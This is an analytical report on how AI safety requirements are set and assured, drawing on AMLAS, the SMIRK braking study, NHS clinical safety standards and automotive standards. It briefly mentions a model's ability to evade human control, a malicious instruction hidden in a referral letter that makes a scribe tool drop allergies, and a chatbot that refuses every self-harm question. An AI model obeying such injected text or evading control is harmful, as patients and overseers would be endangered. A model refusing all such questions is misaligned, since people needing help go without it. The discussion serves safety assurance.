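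Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. That may be good advice, since experts on misinformation and experts on deceptive models can learn a lot from each other. But merging the teams doesn't mean that one test can cover both user safety and technical safety, and a single team can work from two lists of requirements.

### The case for a joint requirement

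One of the best reasons for a joint requirement is that outsiders have difficulty finding out whether a product malfunctioned. To establish this, a regulator needs the product's specification, which the company holds. In Wongbandue's case, a journalist had to obtain Meta's internal standards and try the persona himself before anyone outside the company could judge that it had probably worked as designed. If the rule is that a product must not pose an unreasonable risk, whatever the cause, the regulator can act without establishing whether it malfunctioned.

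Regulating technical safety and user safety separately can also leave a gap. ChatGPT's safeguards became less reliable in long conversations, and people in crisis sometimes have long conversations. A technical regulator might find the average failure rate acceptable, and a consumer regulator might find nothing wrong with the warnings and age limits. Neither would be responsible for the risk that safeguards fail during a long conversation with someone in crisis. The OECD gives a similar reason for covering robustness, security and safety in one principle. It says the three are interlinked, and that poor digital security, for example, can make a connected car or home appliance dangerous.

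A joint regime is also cheaper, which matters to a small manufacturer with one engineer for all its paperwork. Much of the 2026 regulation removes duplication. Bodies that assess products under several EU laws can apply for approval once. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

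The drawback is that if robustness scores and studies of users both count towards "safety", most companies will submit robustness scores because they are cheaper. Fearnley and Habli cite a warning by Ren and colleagues (2025) that lumping properties together can lead to "safetywashing", in which a company presents a generally more capable model as a safer one. A single verdict also hides conflicts between user safety and technical safety. For example, a model that refuses every question about self-harm is easy to certify as robust, but it gives no help to a child who asks one.

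Albergotti, a journalist quoted by Fearnley and Habli, raises a different problem by asking readers to imagine that the US agency responsible for preventing workplace injuries also had to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. The agency would have more work and less clear priorities. This is a better argument against stretching safety to cover every social problem than against combining user safety and technical safety, but even those two need different experts, since a specialist in adversarial attacks is unlikely to know how a relapse into anorexia begins.

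Most of the benefits come from joint enforcement, which doesn't require a joint test. One authority could receive one file, carry out one assessment and answer for any gaps, as long as the file contained separate evidence about how the system behaves and what happens to people. The OECD's two conditions and Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act allow this. Lawmakers can also write a good combined rule if they first name the people and the harm, as the EU did for nudification and some US states have done for companion chatbots.

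The European Commission will have to distinguish user safety from technical safety when it specifies, by 2 August 2027, where makers of high-risk products can skip parts of the AI Act because the law for their sector, such as medical device law, already gives equal or better protection. A sector's rule against dangerous malfunctions and the Act's rule on foreseeable misuse could both appear under "safety". If officials compared only the headings, they might let the malfunction rule replace the misuse rule, and users would lose protection that the regulation says they must keep.

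## Turning a requirement to protect people into requirements on a model

Separate evidence about a system and about its users is useful only if somebody can connect the two. An engineer training a model needs a numerical target, because they can't work towards "nobody gets hurt". Somebody also has to explain why meeting that target would protect people.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for this in six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds a piece to a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The method is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before release and then stay fixed, such as a network that finds pedestrians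 in camera images.

### Following a pedestrian down the chain

Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and work out how a wrong output from the learned component could contribute to each. They use this to write *system safety requirements*, which must also state how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking the acceptable level from an existing system, a standard, or people who know the setting well. The engineers then assign part of these requirements to the learned component and translate that part into terms a tester can measure.

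| Step | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives into someone on a crossing |
| System safety requirement | The car stops for people on or near a crossing |
| Requirement on the learned component | From 50 metres away, it identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position |
| The same requirement in the model's terms | Each box it draws is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian |
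| Performance requirements | It finds the position to within 5 pixels and identifies anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| Robustness requirements | It does so across the expected range of lighting, and whatever the person's pose |

The York example begins at the third row, and the first two rows fill in what it presupposes.

The requirement on the component deliberately doesn't mention machine learning, because at this step the engineers describe what the car needs from whatever detects pedestrians. A human lookout with good eyesight could in principle meet it. How strict the requirement has to be depends on the rest of the car. If a radar would catch a pedestrian the camera component missed, the requirement can allow more misses. If the car relies on a driver to step in, the engineers have to account for people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

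The network outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, so a requirement about people near a crossing has to be restated as a requirement about these boxes. The 10% limit is presumably meant to stop a loose box from putting the person in the wrong place. It is weak on its own because it applies only to boxes that the model produces, and it restricts only how oversized they can be. A model that never draws a box meets the limit, and so does one that draws a box around only a pedestrian's shoe. The performance requirements close most of these gaps.

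Five pixels mean nothing to a pedestrian until someone adds a camera and a distance. Hawkins and colleagues don't specify a camera, but suppose it spreads a 45-degree view over 752 pixels. At 50 metres, each pixel then covers

**2 × 50 m × tan 22.5° ÷ 752 ≈ 5.5 cm,**

so the model may be wrong by about 28 cm, roughly half the width of a person. At 10 metres the same five pixels are less than 6 cm. Replacing the camera with a sharper one would make the requirement stricter without anybody changing a word of it. The limit also says little about the error that matters most to the brakes, which is how far away the person is.

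The accuracy of 0.93 is ambiguous in a more dangerous way, because it doesn't show whether the model's misses are independent. A camera takes many pictures of each pedestrian as the car approaches. If the model has an independent 7% chance of missing a person in each picture, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000. But if a model with the same accuracy always misses the same 7% of people, perhaps those in dark coats, they go undetected until the car reaches them. The robustness requirements are meant to exclude the second model, but they only do so if someone has anticipated the problem with dark coats.

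### What counts as a safety requirement

In AMLAS, the safety requirements on a model always include performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues include security, usability and "soft constraints", such as how easily people can interpret the model, only if they affect safety. For example, a requirement to resist attacks that make the detector overlook pedestrians would qualify, but a requirement to prevent a competitor from stealing the model wouldn't.

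This rule keeps a safety case from including every property someone might want in a model. It also means that a model can meet every safety requirement in an AMLAS safety case while the system falls short of technical safety, which includes resistance to any attack. Whether a weakness belongs in the safety case depends on the hazard analysis, so if the analysts overlook a hazard, the safety case also omits the security requirements related to it.

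Testers can count a model's correct detections or find out how far they can alter an image before the answer changes, but they generally can't measure risk or safety on the model directly, because these also depend on things outside it, such as the car's speed and whether a person is in front of it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph road sign. Misreading it as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph, but a plain accuracy score counts each as one error. They therefore want measures tied to the outputs that the hazard analysis has identified as safety-related, and they warn against relying on any single measure.

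When a model takes over a task from a person, its designers also have to decide before release what level of performance is good enough, usually by setting a number. A driver or a doctor makes that judgment case by case and is accountable for it. York advises domain experts and developers to set the level together over several rounds.

### SMIRK, a worked safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, from a group of Swedish research institutes and companies, applied AMLAS in full in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). As far as they knew, they were the first people other than its inventors to do so. They built an emergency-braking system for a simulated car and published both the software and the safety case.

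SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If this falls below four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, part of a "safety cage", checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the first network detects a pedestrian and both checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

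The system safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians, and the "only if" covers ghost braking, when the car brakes for something that isn't a person. The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. It rated ghost braking as almost impossible for the driver to counteract. The rating for missed pedestrians assumes an attentive driver, and the crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot show how dangerous it can be when that assumption is wrong.

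Borg and colleagues used these two hazards to derive two requirements on the pedestrian component and then a longer list of measurable ones. Most of the measurable requirements use a distance of 80 metres, which is consistent with the 78 metres a car covers in four seconds at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h. An engineering firm that hadn't helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The table gives the main results, with the safety cage switched on where it affects them.

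| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |

The measure based on five-image sequences addresses the problem of the dark coats, since it limits repeated misses of the same person. However, the safety case applies it inconsistently. The requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the tables of results use a limit of 3%. The measured failure rate of 2.3% is within the 3% limit but exceeds the required 1%. Borg and colleagues conclude that the model meets all its requirements, and they may have intended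 a 3% limit all along.

Readers can find such a slip because the team documented *traceability*, the ability to follow each requirement up to the hazard it controls and down to the data and tests that support it. SMIRK's documents include a matrix that links requirements on the training data to the model requirements they serve.

Traceability also reveals what happened to York's numbers. The 93% comes straight from the AMLAS example. The team then checked in the simulator that it was adequate, but didn't derive it from a tolerable number of injuries. The 10% limit on boxes reappears with a different job, as a requirement on the labels in the training data. The model's own boxes face a looser test, based on how well they overlap with the correct box:

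**overlap score = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box.**

A box that contains the whole pedestrian but is 10% too wide and 10% too tall scores 1 ÷ (1.1 × 1.1), or 0.83. SMIRK accepts a score of 0.5, which allows a box with twice the correct area. This is defensible because the car only has to brake, not steer around anyone. In one published example, a box scored 0.4 and counted as a false detection, although braking would have been right.

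The safety cage, which protects people from ghost braking, had a side effect that the averages don't show. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23, but misses rose from 210 to 2,972. Nearly all the additional misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. The system missed him in 54 images without the cage and in 2,600 with it, or 3.8% of the images that showed him. For the businesswoman in the same test, the share was 0.1%. The training images contained no construction workers, so the cage presumably rejected his clothing as unfamiliar. The cage made the car worse at detecting a man who works on roads, yet misses for the whole group stayed within the 7% limit. The system missed an even larger share of pedestrians partly outside the camera's view, 22%, though that figure rests on only 1,031 images.

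The team then tested SMIRK in a driving simulation. It braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, and never braked in the 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and other shapes. Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about one second before impact, and the car hardly slowed down. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car had lost much of its speed by the time it hit them.

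SMIRK met its system safety requirement in all 25 scenarios, even though it hit a person in two of them, because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid a collision. That is sensible, since no braking system can stop a car instantly. But someone who read only that SMIRK met its requirements in every scenario would probably not guess that it hit anyone.

Everything took place in a simulator, in clear daylight on a rural road without other traffic. There was at most one pedestrian, who was always upright and either stood still or walked or ran in a straight line at a constant speed. The tests don't show whether the system would work with a real camera, at dusk, or for a child who stumbles. SMIRK isn't meant to detect people who are sitting or lying on the road. Borg and colleagues also consider the simple shapes they used poor substitutes for the objects a real car must not mistake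 for people, and they left out deliberate attacks. The safety case is valid within the conditions it states, but those conditions exclude much of what makes roads dangerous. Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### York's later work, and general-purpose models

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of AMLAS, keeps the six stages and adds a step for recording assumptions about deployment. Its example uses a stop sign instead of a pedestrian, and this time the paper explains the upper part of the chain.

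They begin with how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing by the number of signs on such a distance gives the limit for a single sign:

**acceptable miss rate per sign = acceptable misses per 1,000 miles ÷ stop signs per 1,000 miles.**

The camera takes several pictures of each sign, so the limit for a single picture also depends on the frame rate and on how the decision software combines the pictures. The distance depends on the car's speed and its brakes on a bad road. The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of pictures taken within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of pictures, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The paper explains the reasoning behind these requirements but doesn't show how it calculated the 95%.

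Requirements may also need to be revisited after release. Paterson and colleagues report that a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, assessed with AMLAS, had a hazard that nobody had identified during design. It could correctly recognise cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue. This discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis. They therefore recommend monitoring both whether the model still meets its requirements and whether the requirements still suit the setting.

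AMLAS covers only the learned component. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, a companion method from York with eight stages that covers the whole system in its environment. Neither method was designed for chatbots. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, not generative AI such as large language models.

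York's researchers have since turned to those models. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines "upstream" safety as work on dangers that don't depend on a particular use, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make bombs. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, which engineers assess in a context of use, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, March 2025) proposed a "balanced, integrated and grounded" form of safety case for AI. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) build on this proposal for general-purpose models in safety-critical settings, such as assistants that talk to patients. They acknowledge that the way developers build such models can be too complex for methods that assume a specific context.

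The same three researchers criticize the AI companies' own safety cases more strongly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published templates. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that this work borrows the name and authority of a practice from the nuclear and aviation industries but leaves out much of its content. The typical argument is that a model is safe to release because tests just before release found no dangerous capability. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but each test is one step in a safety argument based on decisions they made throughout the design. One template uses test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

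This criticism is fair, but it applies more to some harms than to others. If a model can't help anyone design a weapon, it matters little who uses it, and a short argument from tests may be enough. Showing that it can't is hard, however. For a user who is thinking of suicide, removing a capability would not make a chatbot safe. The danger lies in what the chatbot fails to detect, how it replies and what the user does next, so the developer needs the full chain from hazard to model.

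### An invented chatbot and its missed crises

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each week, a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in which somebody discloses a crisis, such as thoughts of suicide. In 7,000 of them, the conversation is short, and the model misses the disclosure 2% of the time. The other 3,000 are long, and there it misses 10%, since safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, as they did in ChatGPT. The number of misses is

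**7,000 × 0.02 + 3,000 × 0.10 = 140 + 300 = 440,**

so the model detects 95.6% of disclosures on average. The app also keeps a helpline visible at all times, and this reaches half of the people whose crisis the model misses. That leaves 440 × 0.5 = 220 people a week without help. The calculation assumes that every conversation involves a different person and that everyone whose crisis the model detects gets help.

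Suppose the company and its clinical advisers decide that at most 1% of these people, or 100 a week, may go without help. This limit is a judgment about tolerable risk, which testing the model cannot determine. The company could write three requirements to meet it.

| What the requirement covers | Requirement | Now | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's protection | At most 1% of users who disclose a crisis go without help | 2.2% | Whether to improve the model or the helpline |
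| Model | It misses at most 2% of disclosures in short conversations, and at most 2% in long ones | 2% and 10% | Whether anything else catches the people it misses |
| Product | The helpline reaches at least half of the people the model misses | 50% | How many people depend on it |

If the chatbot meets the requirements on the model and the product, the number of people without help is at the limit of 100 (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5).

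The requirement on the model sets separate limits for short and long conversations because the average across both is misleading. The model would already meet a requirement to detect at least 95% of disclosures overall, but 220 people would still go without help. Long conversations make up 30% of the total but produce 68% of the misses. The average can also get worse without any change to the model. If half of the conversations were long, there would be 600 misses, and 300 people would go without help.

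The helpline's 50% is an average too. Suppose it reaches 80% of the people missed in short conversations but only 36% of those missed in long ones, perhaps because people stop noticing a banner after two hours. It still reaches half overall, so 220 people still go without help. Of these, 192 were in long conversations, where 6.4% of users now go without help, compared with 0.4% in short ones. A company that cares about the most isolated users would want to split the requirement on people's protection by conversation length too.

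The figure of 220 measures what matters, but an engineer can't do much with it alone. The company could reach its limit by retraining the model until it missed only 2% of disclosures in long conversations, or by leaving the model alone and making the helpline reach 77% of the people the model misses. Under AMLAS's rule on redundancy, a better helpline would justify a less demanding requirement on the model, just as a second sensor does in a car. But changing one part without revisiting the other can push the company over its limit. If a designer later moves the helpline into a menu and its reach falls to 20%, a model that misses 2% still passes every test, but 160 people a week go without help instead of 100.

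Traceability helps when the design changes. If the record of the 2% limit includes the assumption that the helpline reaches half of missed users, a designer who moves the helpline can find out which calculation to redo. Otherwise, the model team may learn of the change only from an incident.

A real set of requirements would also need an "only if" condition to limit false alarms. A model that treated every conversation as a crisis would miss no one in crisis, but users would soon learn to ignore its warnings, and some might stop confiding in it. SMIRK's requirements include a separate limit on false detections. A chatbot's developer would need a similar limit and would have to test the model against it on ordinary conversations, including those in which people use phrases like "this deadline is killing me".

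### The weak joint

The arithmetic makes the chain look tighter than it is. What the company needs to be true is an implication:

**requirements on the model and product + assumptions about people ⇒ people are protected.**

Verification shows whether the model and the product meet their requirements, while validation has to show that meeting those requirements protects people. The methods for validation are much weaker. Hawkins and colleagues name two common ones, review by domain experts and simulation of a system that meets the requirements. They also describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly expect from a component and what they manage to write down. In open settings, they consider it very hard to write a credible set of requirements, let alone a complete one.

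An AMLAS safety case assumes that the system's engineers have correctly identified the requirements they set for the learned component, and leaves the evidence for that part of the problem to the safety case for the whole system. This division of labour is reasonable for a carmaker, which employs people to do both. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model may have no safety case for the whole system, and so no evidence to support the assumption.

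SMIRK's team validated its requirements through a formal inspection. Reviewers read the specification individually, each from an assigned perspective, and met two weeks later to compare findings. The inspection added requirements to detect pedestrians whatever their size and appearance. But the reviewers came from the organisations that built SMIRK, and reviewers can only find omissions they think of. Even with the requirement on appearance, the safety cage rejected the construction worker in thousands of images.

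Even specialists can set a requirement on a model that doesn't guarantee the requirements it came from. For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues turn their three requirements on the component into a single one on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score combines how many signs a detector finds (recall), how many of its detections are right (precision) and how well its boxes fit. For one kind of object, it is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Suppose a detector finds 92% of stop signs with perfect boxes and no false alarms, but never finds the other 8%. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92 and 0 beyond it, so the area is 0.92. The detector meets the requirement on the model but not the component requirement to find signs in 95% of pictures.

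The paper's proposed justification doesn't close this gap. It is meant to show that the precision score isn't needlessly strict, because a box too inaccurate for the score would also break the 1.2-metre limit. To show that the score protects people, it would have to establish the reverse, that every detector which breaks the limits on distance and missed signs also fails the score. The example is only an illustration, and the paper lists the choice of precise metrics among its open questions. Still, the example comes from the people who devised the method, and it involves a simple case, an object with a standard shape and colour.

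The chatbot's chain is harder to validate because its assumptions are about what distressed people do. Experts can review the helpline's wording, and tests with simulated users can show whether the model notices a disclosure after 200 messages, but not whether a real user would call. The company can count taps on the helpline button, but this count misses people who dialled the number on another phone and includes people who hung up before anyone answered. Removing the helpline for some users would be unethical, but the company could compare two designs of it and ask users who agree to follow-up what happened next. Unless it does, the 50% remains a guess. The model could then meet its 2% limit every week without anyone knowing whether 100 people were going without help, or 180 if the helpline reached only one in ten.

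## How healthcare and carmakers assure the two separately

Hospitals and carmakers work under standards that fix which documents they keep, what each contains and who signs it, whereas a company that builds a chatbot can largely choose how to connect its tests with what happens to people. England's National Health Service (NHS) divides safety assurance mainly by who is responsible, with one safety case from the manufacturer and another from the organisation that puts the product into use. Carmakers divide it mainly by cause, with separate standards for faults, for functions that are inadequate even when nothing is faulty, and for attacks.

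### Two safety cases for one product

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them, such as hospital trusts. DCB stands for the Data Coordination Board, which published both standards. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018.

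Under both standards, a *clinical safety officer*, a clinician trained in digital risk, leads the work. The officer keeps a *hazard log*, which lists the ways the product could contribute to harming a patient, with the causes, controls and remaining risk for each. The log supports a clinical safety case, and the officer approves a report that summarises the case.

A manufacturer writes one safety case for a product and reuses it for every customer, while each customer has to write its own. A product used in 100 hospitals should therefore have 101 safety cases. Each hospital needs its own because the risk to patients depends on local conditions, such as how rushed the staff are and which other systems the product connects to.

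The two files are linked when a manufacturer cannot control a risk through the product itself and transfers the control to the customer, for example by stating that staff need training. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that manufacturers must tell customers about transferred controls and share their safety case report. NHS England's *Clinical safety* describes the same mechanism for its standard on bookings and referrals. The programme uses the hazard log to transfer risks outside its boundary to the relevant party, and suppliers and providers must include those risks in their own logs.

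Shahidipour points out that both standards cover risk to patients only. The NHS safety cases therefore mostly protect people other than the user, and they do not cover clinicians' burnout. DCB0129 does count psychological trauma as harm, so the NHS already recognises psychological harm to patients, as the York group wants system safety to do in general.

NHS organisations must "have regard to" the two standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply with them. Parliament has since changed the law so that information standards can impose a duty to comply. This power took effect in July 2025 and was extended to cover IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers. Its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* invited comments on such a revision until 11 September 2026.

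### Five headings and five signatures

An NHS buyer must also check matters other than clinical safety, using a standard form. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* divides the form into five parts and suggests an accountable officer for each. A revision in February 2026 cut the number of questions by a quarter but kept the five parts. The middle column below gives illustrative questions for an AI note-taking tool.

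| Part of the form | A question it might raise | Accountable officer, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety | Could a missing line in a note hurt a patient? | Chief clinical information officer |
| Data protection | How long does the supplier keep recordings? | Data protection officer |
| Technical security | Could an outsider alter a note? | Chief information security officer |
| Interoperability | Does the note reach the right field of the right record? | Chief information officer |
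| Usability and accessibility | Can a clinician find and correct an error quickly? | Chief technology officer |

With this form, a product can't pass on clinical safety just because its encryption is good. But the answers to several of the other questions also affect patients. For example, the clinical safety officer needs to know if clinicians can't easily spot an error, but the suggested experts for usability are a technical architect and a business analyst.

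The form has no separate heading for how accurately an AI system performs, so buyers have to cover accuracy through the clinical safety case, monitoring and the contract. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to define measures of accuracy, reliability and uptime, and gives 99.9% availability as an example of a contract term. That figure would allow almost nine hours of downtime a year. Availability doesn't measure accuracy, so a note-taking tool could meet the term and still leave every allergy out of the notes.

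The same guidance lists output errors, system unavailability, failed integration and data loss as technical risks, and separately lists missing critical information, incorrect information and delayed outputs as clinical hazards. The two lists describe much the same events, one from the system's side and the other from the patient's, and someone has to link them in the hazard log.

### When the product is also a medical device

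Medical device manufacturers follow two further standards. Under ISO 14971, they identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep checking them after the product is on sale. The standard covers harm to patients, users and other people, including nurses, as well as to property and the environment. Manufacturers can keep the resulting file private, unlike the safety case report under DCB0129, but they must disclose the risks that remain.

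IEC 62366-1 covers *use error*, where something a user does, or fails to do, leads to a result that the manufacturer didn't intend or the user didn't expect. It is called "use error", not "user error", because the cause may be a confusing screen rather than a careless person. Manufacturers must find the situations where a use error could cause harm, design the interface to prevent it, and then watch representative users try the finished product. The standard doesn't cover deliberate misuse that no reasonable interface could prevent.

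Whether an AI note-taker has to meet these standards depends on what its manufacturer says it is for. In July 2026 Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gave nine examples in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. The MHRA concludes that a tool is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. A tool that suggests diagnoses is a device, and so is one that orders tests without human approval. One example does the same as the simple summariser, but it is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

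NHS England says DCB0129 applies to digital products in the NHS whether or not they are medical devices. A summariser that isn't a medical device therefore still needs a hazard log, but its maker has no legal duty to run user trials to test whether clinicians notice its mistakes.

### A missing allergy

In a hypothetical outpatient clinic that uses such a summariser, a patient mentions in passing that penicillin once made her throat swell. The tool leaves this out of the note, which the doctor skims and approves. Four months later, another doctor finds no allergy in the record and prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin.

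Omissions like this one seem more common than inventions. HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) reports on a pilot in which physicians reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes. They found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%, although 94.7% had no significant error. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a doctor can recognise a false statement on the screen but has to remember the consultation to notice that something is missing, perhaps after seeing three more patients.

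The clinic and the manufacturer might divide the hazard as follows.

| Cause | Control | Type of control | Where it is logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool mishears "penicillin" | Tests of drug names with different accents and microphones | Technical | Manufacturer's log |
| The tool hears it but treats it as small talk | A second program searches the transcript for allergies and lists them separately | Technical | Manufacturer's log |
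| The allergy is in the note but never reaches the allergy field of the record | A test with the clinic's own record system | Technical | Both logs |
| The doctor approves the note without noticing the gap | Review before approval, with training and time to do it | Human | Manufacturer's log as a transferred control, then the clinic's log |

The manufacturer's safety officer signs off the technical controls in the product. The clinic's safety officer has to judge whether the doctor's review of the tool's output will work in a clinic with ten-minute appointments. The doctor does this review but doesn't keep either officer's log. NHS England's letter to health service leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), states that users remain responsible for checking and approving what the tool produces.

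Under IEC 62366-1, the lapse in the doctor's review in the last row would be a use error, which the manufacturer should expect and design against. The DCB standards treat the review itself as a control that reduces the risk. Both descriptions are correct, and a good safety case needs both because a control that people predictably fail to carry out does little to reduce the risk. MHRA applies similar reasoning to warnings, which both it and Guide 51 rank last among ways to reduce risk.

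The technical control and the human one also affect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients at the clinic mention 1,000 new allergies a year. The tool omits 3% of them and doctors notice 60% of the omissions, which leaves

**1,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 12 missing allergies.**

An update then reduces the omissions to 1%. If the doctors are as careful as before, four allergies go missing. But if they have come to trust the tool and now notice only 20% of the omissions, eight go missing. The tool's omissions have then fallen by two-thirds, but the number of missing allergies has fallen by only a third. The manufacturer measures how often the tool omits an allergy, and the clinic is responsible for how often doctors notice, so each could report honestly without anyone seeing the total. The letter to NHS leaders at least asks for contracts that let them check performance whenever the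 supplier updates the AI model.

The second percentage is hard to measure from ordinary use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines feedback that physicians in a large US hospital system sent from inside a note-taking app. The data covered 50,123 consultations by 470 physicians, but only 55 physicians left written feedback, on 467 consultations, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments. After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, medication errors were the largest group, at 72 of 390.

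This shows that the hazard is real but not how common it is. Physicians may correct an error without reporting it, as Dai and colleagues note, and they can't report one they never noticed. The hospital could learn more by planting known omissions in practice notes and counting how many its doctors find. IEC 62366-1 would call for roughly this kind of trial if the tool were a medical device.

### Four standards for one car

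A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, like the simulated one in SMIRK, can fail to protect them for different reasons. The first three standards below each cover one kind of cause, and the fourth covers a kind of component.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A coding error cancels the command to brake |
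| ISO 21448 (2022) | A function that is inadequate without any fault, and foreseeable misuse | The camera can't distinguish a dark coat from the road at dusk |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity | An intruder sends false messages that switch off the brakes' automatic response |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components | The training images contained too few people in wheelchairs |

*ISO 26262.* Engineers rate each possible malfunction for severity (0 to 3), exposure to the driving situation (0 to 4) and controllability (0 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). A table in the standard converts the ratings into a grade from A to D, or into no grade if ordinary quality control is sufficient. When none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result:

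**10 = D, 9 = C, 8 = B, 7 = A, 6 or less = no grade.**

Full braking for no reason on a motorway could rate 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives grade D, the strictest. If drivers behind could usually avoid a collision, the last rating would drop to 2 and the grade to C. Higher grades require stricter methods and more independent review. For grade D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours of operation.

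ISO 26262 deals with technical failures, but engineers decide how strictly to prevent each one based on how badly it could hurt somebody. Many technical failures get no safety grade. For example, a dashboard that repeatedly displayed irrelevant words would be a matter for quality control.

*ISO 21448.* A car can meet every requirement in ISO 26262 and still drive into someone, because that standard takes the intended function as given. ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering what engineers call "safety of the intended functionality". They look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or a reflection, that lead a fault-free system to do something dangerous. They also consider what drivers will predictably do. The weakness behind Tesla's Autopilot recall falls under this standard, and even a perfect safety file based on faults could have missed it. The standard excludes deliberate abuse, much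 as IEC 62366-1 does.

Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous. They can redesign the function to handle known hazards. Unknown hazards are harder to address, and engineers look for them mainly through more driving, more simulation and monitoring after sale. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one serious event in 10 million kilometres, a company would need to drive about 30 million kilometres without one. A substantial software update could make that result out of date.

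An analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 starts with an attacker. Engineers assess how feasible an attack is and rate the damage it could do to safety, finances, vehicle operation, and privacy. The analysis therefore covers harms that the two safety standards leave out, such as a thief unlocking a parked car without hurting anyone. Security also has more legal force in many countries, because a United Nations regulation requires a certified cybersecurity management system before new vehicle types can be approved.

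ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It doesn't add a fourth kind of cause. A neural network can malfunction because of a coding error or a damaged chip, or it can run without malfunctioning and still give a wrong answer because of what it learned. ISO 26262 covers the first problem and ISO 21448 the second, but engineers often can't separate the two. For example, a mislabelled training image is a development mistake, like a bug, but its effect on the road is an inadequate function. ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers one process for an AI component's requirements, data, testing and monitoring, much as AMLAS does.

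### Sorting by owner or by cause

The carmakers' scheme would classify the missing allergy differently, depending on its cause. A dropped connection that loses half the recording would be a malfunction. If the tool transcribed every word but classed the remark about penicillin as unimportant, nothing would have broken, so the problem would be an inadequate function. If a malicious instruction hidden in a referral letter made the tool drop allergies, that would be an attack. In the NHS, the manufacturer logs the first two together, while a different officer reviews the third under technical security.

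Sorting by cause helps an engineer choose a remedy, since a backup connection won't fix a tool's poor judgment. The NHS scheme better ensures that each control has an owner. When a clinic switches on a new feature, its own safety officer has to consider it, even if the manufacturer tested the feature thoroughly elsewhere.

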